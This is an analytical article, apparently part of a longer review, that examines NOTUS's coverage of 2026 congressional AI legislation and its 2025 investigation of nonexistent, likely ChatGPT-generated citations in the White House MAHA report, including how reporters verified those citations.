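In March 2026 the White House published a framework for national AI legislation. It gave Congress little detail, and Republicans disagreed in public about AI's effects on voters and children, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026). The next serious text was a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*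 (2026) reported that it would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and make the most powerful AI labs open up their models. States could still pass general laws that also affect AI, and could regulate models after their release, according to StateScoop's report on a letter from state legislators who opposed the draft.

NOTUS covered the draft in July in *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom*, whose main finding is that expertise in AI, or at least a reputation for it, now helps politicians rise. The story's few sentences on the draft mention federal power to intervene in the release of AI models, transparency requirements for AI companies, and language that "could limit" state regulation. They leave out the three-year term and the exceptions, which a state legislator would most need to know.

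The NOTUS story does include political background that the other two reports lack. An unnamed source said Trahan was planning to run for vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus. The draft had won support from some AI safety advocates and industry insiders, which could help her, but it had also angered Democrats who oppose preemption. Obernolte had become the House Republicans' policy chair earlier in the year, and his predecessor, Kevin Hern, told NOTUS that Obernolte's knowledge of AI was one reason he was right for the job. These details help explain why two ambitious members would put their names on a risky compromise.

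By then the two sponsors were reportedly revising the draft, so even an accurate summary from June could be outdated by July. A discussion draft has no bill number and no history on Congress.gov. Once a member introduces a bill, the site keeps each published version with its date, so a careful citation includes both the bill and the version.

A reader of the July story could also easily mistake one member's view for the party's. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, told NOTUS that Democrats could be "on the side of everyday people" on AI while Republicans sided with technology billionaires. He was speaking for one side of a split among Democrats. In the same story, Trahan was writing a bill with a Republican. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) had described the split a month earlier, with some Democrats looking for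 compromise and others for sweeping regulation.

### The White House in autumn 2026

Congress's options depend on what Trump will sign, and his tone changed during the autumn. NOTUS's July story had reported that Vice President JD Vance, a longtime advocate of light regulation, had begun to call for stronger restrictions. Trump at first took the opposite position. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation.

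Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026) reports that in early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026) reports that on November 19, the day the House caucus launched, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". The Record's story that day referred to the White House's "steadfast opposition" to regulating AI. That describes the policy fairly but leaves out the change in tone, which is part of why Beyer's hope for 2027 is less far-fetched than his earlier ones.

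None of these remarks binds Trump. Anyone can check the published December 2025 order, and a signature or veto would be equally easy to confirm. Until he signs or vetoes a bill, a story about what he would accept describes his attitude at the time, so it needs a date.

### What the coverage reaches

NOTUS has also covered Congress's own use of AI. In *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI*, Larreal (2026) reported in April that some Democrats wanted their party to use more AI-made content in its messaging. The headline broadens "some Democrats" to "lawmakers". In another story, on AI tools in House offices, Larreal quoted an unnamed aide to the House Administration Committee who said that the push to adopt the tools was bipartisan and careful. The committee helps set the House's rules for such tools, so the aide was assessing work the committee had a part in, and readers can't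 weigh the aide's record or role.

The coverage is strongest on factions, ambitions and members' opinions. It gives little detail on the terms of bills, as the stories on the 2025 ban and the 2026 draft show, and even less on the technical evidence about AI risk. NOTUS quoted or interviewed 16 named people for those two stories: 13 members of Congress, a union official, a Democratic consultant and a lobbyist for AI safety. None was a researcher who tests AI models, although Obernolte has a graduate degree in AI. Trahan told NOTUS that "earth-shattering AI news" arrives practically every week, but the story includes no examples.

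The outlet also returns to the same people. Six of the seven House members in the July story were founding members of the AI safety caucus in November. They are the obvious people to call because they work on AI, but they are much more interested in it than the average member, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence of what the House will pass. In late September 2026, when warnings about AI were all over the news, News From The States judged in *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a fairly toothless one on electricity costs.

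Other outlets are better starting points for the bills themselves. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, selected five of the dozens of bills then before Congress in a story for the Washington Examiner. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported for Axios the next day that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Congress.gov shows whether a bill like theirs has gained cosponsors, had a committee vote or reached the floor. A bill that has done none of these is a long way from becoming law, even if its sponsors sound confident.

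## The MAHA report investigation and the outlet's reception

NOTUS's best-known story relied on document checking, which is rare in its coverage of AI bills. In February 2025, President Trump set up the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and gave it 100 days to assess children's health. The commission's 73-page report, published on May 22, had 522 footnotes. It blamed chronic illness in children on chemicals, screens and overmedication, among other things, and Kennedy described its science as "gold-standard". A week later, NOTUS reported in *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* that seven of the sources did not appear to exist.

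### How the reporters checked the citations

Emily Kennard and Margaret Manto, the two AJI fellows who wrote the story, went through all 522 citations. This took five days, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. Manto's training as a biologist at MIT probably helped.

The reporters checked the references by searching for the titles, looking at the contents of the journal issues, trying the links and asking the supposed authors. Anyone could repeat this method, because a reference to a journal article gives a title, authors, an issue and often a DOI (a permanent link to the paper), and a reader can check each separately.

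The MAHA report credited Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, with a paper in JAMA Pediatrics on teenagers' mental health during the pandemic. The cited issue contained no such paper, the link didn't work, and Keyes told NOTUS that she hadn't written it, although she does study the subject. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, repeated the searches for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and also found nothing. The two articles quote the fake title slightly differently ("substance abuse" in NOTUS, "substance use" in PolitiFact), so one of them miscopied it. Such a small error can make a title search fail, so it helps to check the journal issue as well.

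Harold Farber, a children's lung specialist, denied writing a paper on asthma drugs that the report listed under his name. A Google search for its exact title led only to the MAHA report. Two papers on drug advertising were missing from the contents pages of their supposed journals. One listed Robert Findling as an author, but his university said he had never written such an article. The reporters could not find a Google Scholar profile for the other paper's first author. The missing profile is weak evidence by itself, since many real researchers have none, but the paper's absence from the journal's contents page is strong evidence that it was never published there.

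The story describes only these four of the seven nonexistent papers. It also gives three main examples of real studies that the report misread, which may be why Tuquero counts four nonexistent papers and three mischaracterized ones. NOTUS states clearly in its follow-up that all seven were nonexistent. According to The BMJ's *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report*, The New York Times then found two more, which would bring the total to nine.

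NOTUS also found dozens of smaller errors, such as broken links, wrong authors and wrong issue numbers. The Washington Post counted some of them in a story that the Daily Herald also ran, under the title *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*. At least 37 footnotes appeared more than once, and at least 21 links were dead. Just under half of the citations had links, so about 8% of the links didn't work, which is a lot for a document one week old.

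The misread studies were arguably a bigger problem than the invented ones, because a reader who looked them up would find a real paper. The report cited one review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs. Joanne McKenzie, a statistician on that review, told NOTUS that it compared antidepressants only with each other and with a placebo. Mariana Figueiro said the report used her sleep study to support a claim about children, although her subjects were college students.

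A spot check would probably have missed the fake papers. Marion Nestle, who writes about food policy, had discussed the report on her blog the week before without noticing anything wrong. In *The MAHA Commission Report*, Nestle (2025) said she had checked only the reference to her own book, which was a bit garbled. She then looked at a couple of others on food, which seemed basically fine. Someone who picks three of the 522 citations at random has only about a 4% chance of including one of the seven fakes NOTUS found.

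### The official explanation and the corrected report

The health department did not answer NOTUS's questions before publication. That afternoon the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues", and the department later said it had corrected "minor citation and formatting errors". That description reasonably fits a wrong issue number, but not a citation of a paper that doesn't exist.

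Calley Means, an ally of Kennedy, called the errors a "great disservice" to Trump and Kennedy, but claimed that "not one word of the MAHA report" had been "factually corrected", according to Medical Economics (2025). Tuquero compared the versions and found otherwise. The first version said doctors overprescribed drugs in an estimated 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases, and the new one dropped those figures. It also softened a claim about antidepressant advertising and supported it with a 2006 study of data from 1994 to 2001.

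In another case, nobody had checked the source properly, but the claim turned out to be roughly right. The MAHA report cited the fake Keyes paper to say that 20–25% of teenagers had symptoms of anxiety and 15–20% had symptoms of depression. The replacement source, a report from the health research group KFF, gave 21% and 17%.

The White House handled the corrections badly. Earlier that week it had added notes to the text marking changes to five citations, as a scientific journal would. On the day of the NOTUS story it stopped marking changes and deleted those notes. NOTUS used copies of the report saved by the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, to show that one batch of corrections had appeared between 10:15 a.m. and 3:28 p.m.

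By then officials had changed at least 18 citations and replaced all seven of the nonexistent studies NOTUS had identified. Some of the new citations were wrong too. Officials replaced the review McKenzie had worked on with one by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers, who told NOTUS that it covered adults and couldn't be used for adolescents. They also replaced the invented paper attributed to Farber with his real study of a single Medicaid program in Texas. Before the first story ran, Farber had told NOTUS that applying that study to the whole country would take "a tremendous leap of faith". A third correction changed the title, year and journal in a citation on school recess, but the paper now cited still didn't support the report's claim that recess had declined since the 1970s.

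NOTUS's examples can't show how common such misreadings were, because the reporters were looking for problems. Marcus, Monaghan and colleagues measured this in *Citation Accuracy in the Make America Healthy Again Report (MAHA)*, published in the American Journal of Bioethics. Two of the four researchers independently rated each of the report's 154 citations to peer-reviewed empirical studies. They rated 48.7% accurate, 31.2% partially accurate and 20.1% inaccurate. An earlier study using the same scale had rated 81.2% of citations in major psychology journals accurate. The results support NOTUS's broader complaint, though the ratings involve some judgment and the raters knew whose report they were reading. When they couldn't agree, they chose the milder rating.

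They also say that one nonexistent study remained in the revised report, while NOTUS says the White House replaced all seven on its list. Both could be right, since other reporters had found fake papers that NOTUS had not listed.

### Whether AI made up the citations

NOTUS's first story showed that the papers did not exist, but it didn't mention AI or say how they had got into the report. The direct evidence of AI use came later that day from The Washington Post, which found the text "oaicite" in some of the report's web addresses. ChatGPT users had previously reported seeing this text in the chatbot's answers, and "oai" stands for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In its newsletter the next morning, NOTUS credited the Post with the discovery and noted that the health department still hadn't said whether it had used AI.

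The Post called the marker "a definitive sign that the research was collected using artificial intelligence". That is hard to dispute for the references that carried it, because a person typing out a web address has no reason to add it. But the one marked reference that the Post describes in detail was to a real article on baby formula from Wirecutter, the New York Times's product review site. The marker therefore shows that someone copied references from ChatGPT, not that ChatGPT invented Keyes's paper or wrote any of the report's text.

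The argument that AI invented the missing papers is based on how their citations looked. The fake references listed reputable journals, realistic DOIs and, in several cases, real experts on the subject. Chatbots sometimes produce false information that sounds right, which researchers call hallucination. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told PolitiFact that correctly structured citations to papers that don't exist are a hallmark of hallucination.

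People also make mistakes in citations. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a study of references that match no known publication, uses the rate of such references before chatbots existed as a baseline and treats only the later increase as a sign of hallucination. That works for a large body of papers, but a single government report has no baseline. The repeated footnotes and dead links in the MAHA report are weak evidence of AI use because a rushed human team could easily have produced them.

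Someone almost certainly used ChatGPT to collect some of the references. AI probably also invented most of the missing papers, since it is less likely that a person made up plausible studies and attached real scientists' names to them. It is unclear whether AI also wrote parts of the report or misread the real studies. A careful citation would credit NOTUS with finding that some of the cited studies did not exist and the Post with finding the signs of AI use.

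The same NOTUS newsletter reported that members of Congress used chatbots too. Aaron Bean, a Florida Republican, said he could ask ChatGPT for the 1978 unemployment rate. George Whitesides, who later co-founded the House AI safety caucus, said he used Google's Gemini "all the time" for summaries.

### Who used the story

Other newsrooms picked up the investigation within a day. Undark reprinted it as *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025), and Manto discussed it in an NPR interview, which WRVO carried as *The Trump administration's report on kids' health cites made-up scientific studies* (2025). Agricultural economists at the University of Illinois cited it in farmdoc daily (2025). All three relied on NOTUS's work, so they don't independently confirm it. The Post, PolitiFact and the bioethics researchers did their own checking.

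Democratic senators told NOTUS that they were disappointed but not surprised. The strongest reactions on AI came after the Post's story, when Chris Van Hollen of Maryland called the possible use of AI to shape policy dangerous and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts said it was "shameful" that parents had to think about AI-generated studies in a White House report.

There is no sign that NOTUS's stories on AI super PACs, lobbying or legislation were taken up in the same way. Fewer people have therefore had a reason to check them, though that doesn't make them wrong.

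### Awards

The MAHA investigation won a national science journalism award. The outlet's other honors were mostly for political reporting:

| Award | Recipient | Work |
|---|---|---|
| AAAS Kavli Science Journalism Awards 2025: Silver Award, small outlets | Emily Kennard and Margaret Manto | The MAHA report investigation |
| Livingston Awards 2025: finalist, national reporting | Jasmine Wright | Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign |
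| National Headliner Awards 2026: third place, online government and political coverage | Dave Levinthal | Lawmakers who broke financial disclosure and conflict-of-interest laws |
| Folio Awards 2026: government accountability reporting | Dave Levinthal | The renaming of the Gulf of Mexico |

None of these was for coverage of AI policy. The first, from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), recognized the work on faulty and nonexistent citations, according to NOTUS's announcement. Wallace House (2025), which runs the Livingston Awards for journalists under 35, named Wright's entry as one of 19 national finalists.

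Levinthal's Headliner award is the most relevant to the outlet's reporting on AI money because it was for work with the same congressional disclosures that *Capitol Gains* uses. NOTUS itself says the reporting led some lawmakers to reconsider trading stocks.

When it announced the Folio Award, NOTUS listed other subjects on which it had obtained records through public records laws, including "forever chemicals", an airspace shutdown around El Paso and the work schedule of Virginia's lieutenant governor. AI wasn't on the list, although federal agencies' use of it would be an obvious subject for such requests.

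### Criticism

The main criticism of the MAHA story came from the government, which said that the errors were minor and that the press should "focus on what matters". A White House aide told NOTUS that most of the report was still accurate. NOTUS responded in its newsletter that the replacement sources seemed to be real but might not support the report's claims, and its follow-up story showed that several didn't. This was a good answer because it addressed the report's substance, which officials had said was unaffected.

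In its original story, NOTUS wrote that the errors "could indicate lessening concern for scientific accuracy at the highest levels" of government, and linked them to cuts in research funding and to the administration's views on vaccines and gender-affirming care. A critic looking for political bias could fairly quote that sentence, because haste or a careless contractor would explain fake citations just as well, but it has no bearing on whether the papers exist.

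Published doubts about the outlet itself are mostly about its business. Edward Wasserman, a former journalism dean, is the clearest critic of the 2026 expansion and questioned the finances of combining national and local news. Briefly's *NOTUS plans to rebrand and build "the next great Washington newsroom"* quotes the outlet's plan, which promised "the audience focus required to build a sustainable news organization". That goal doesn't answer Wasserman's question about money. Until the planned subscriptions bring in enough, the newsroom depends on Allbritton's willingness to keep paying. Many of its new reporters have already seen what can happen when one rich owner decides to cut costs at The Washington Post, which Jeff Bezos owned at the time of its February layoffs.

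Nobody seems to have published an assessment of the outlet's AI coverage as a whole. Outside critics also don't appear to have pointed out the factual slips in its stories on Leading the Future's finances and the 2025 ban on state AI laws, so the lack of complaints is poor evidence that its AI stories are accurate.
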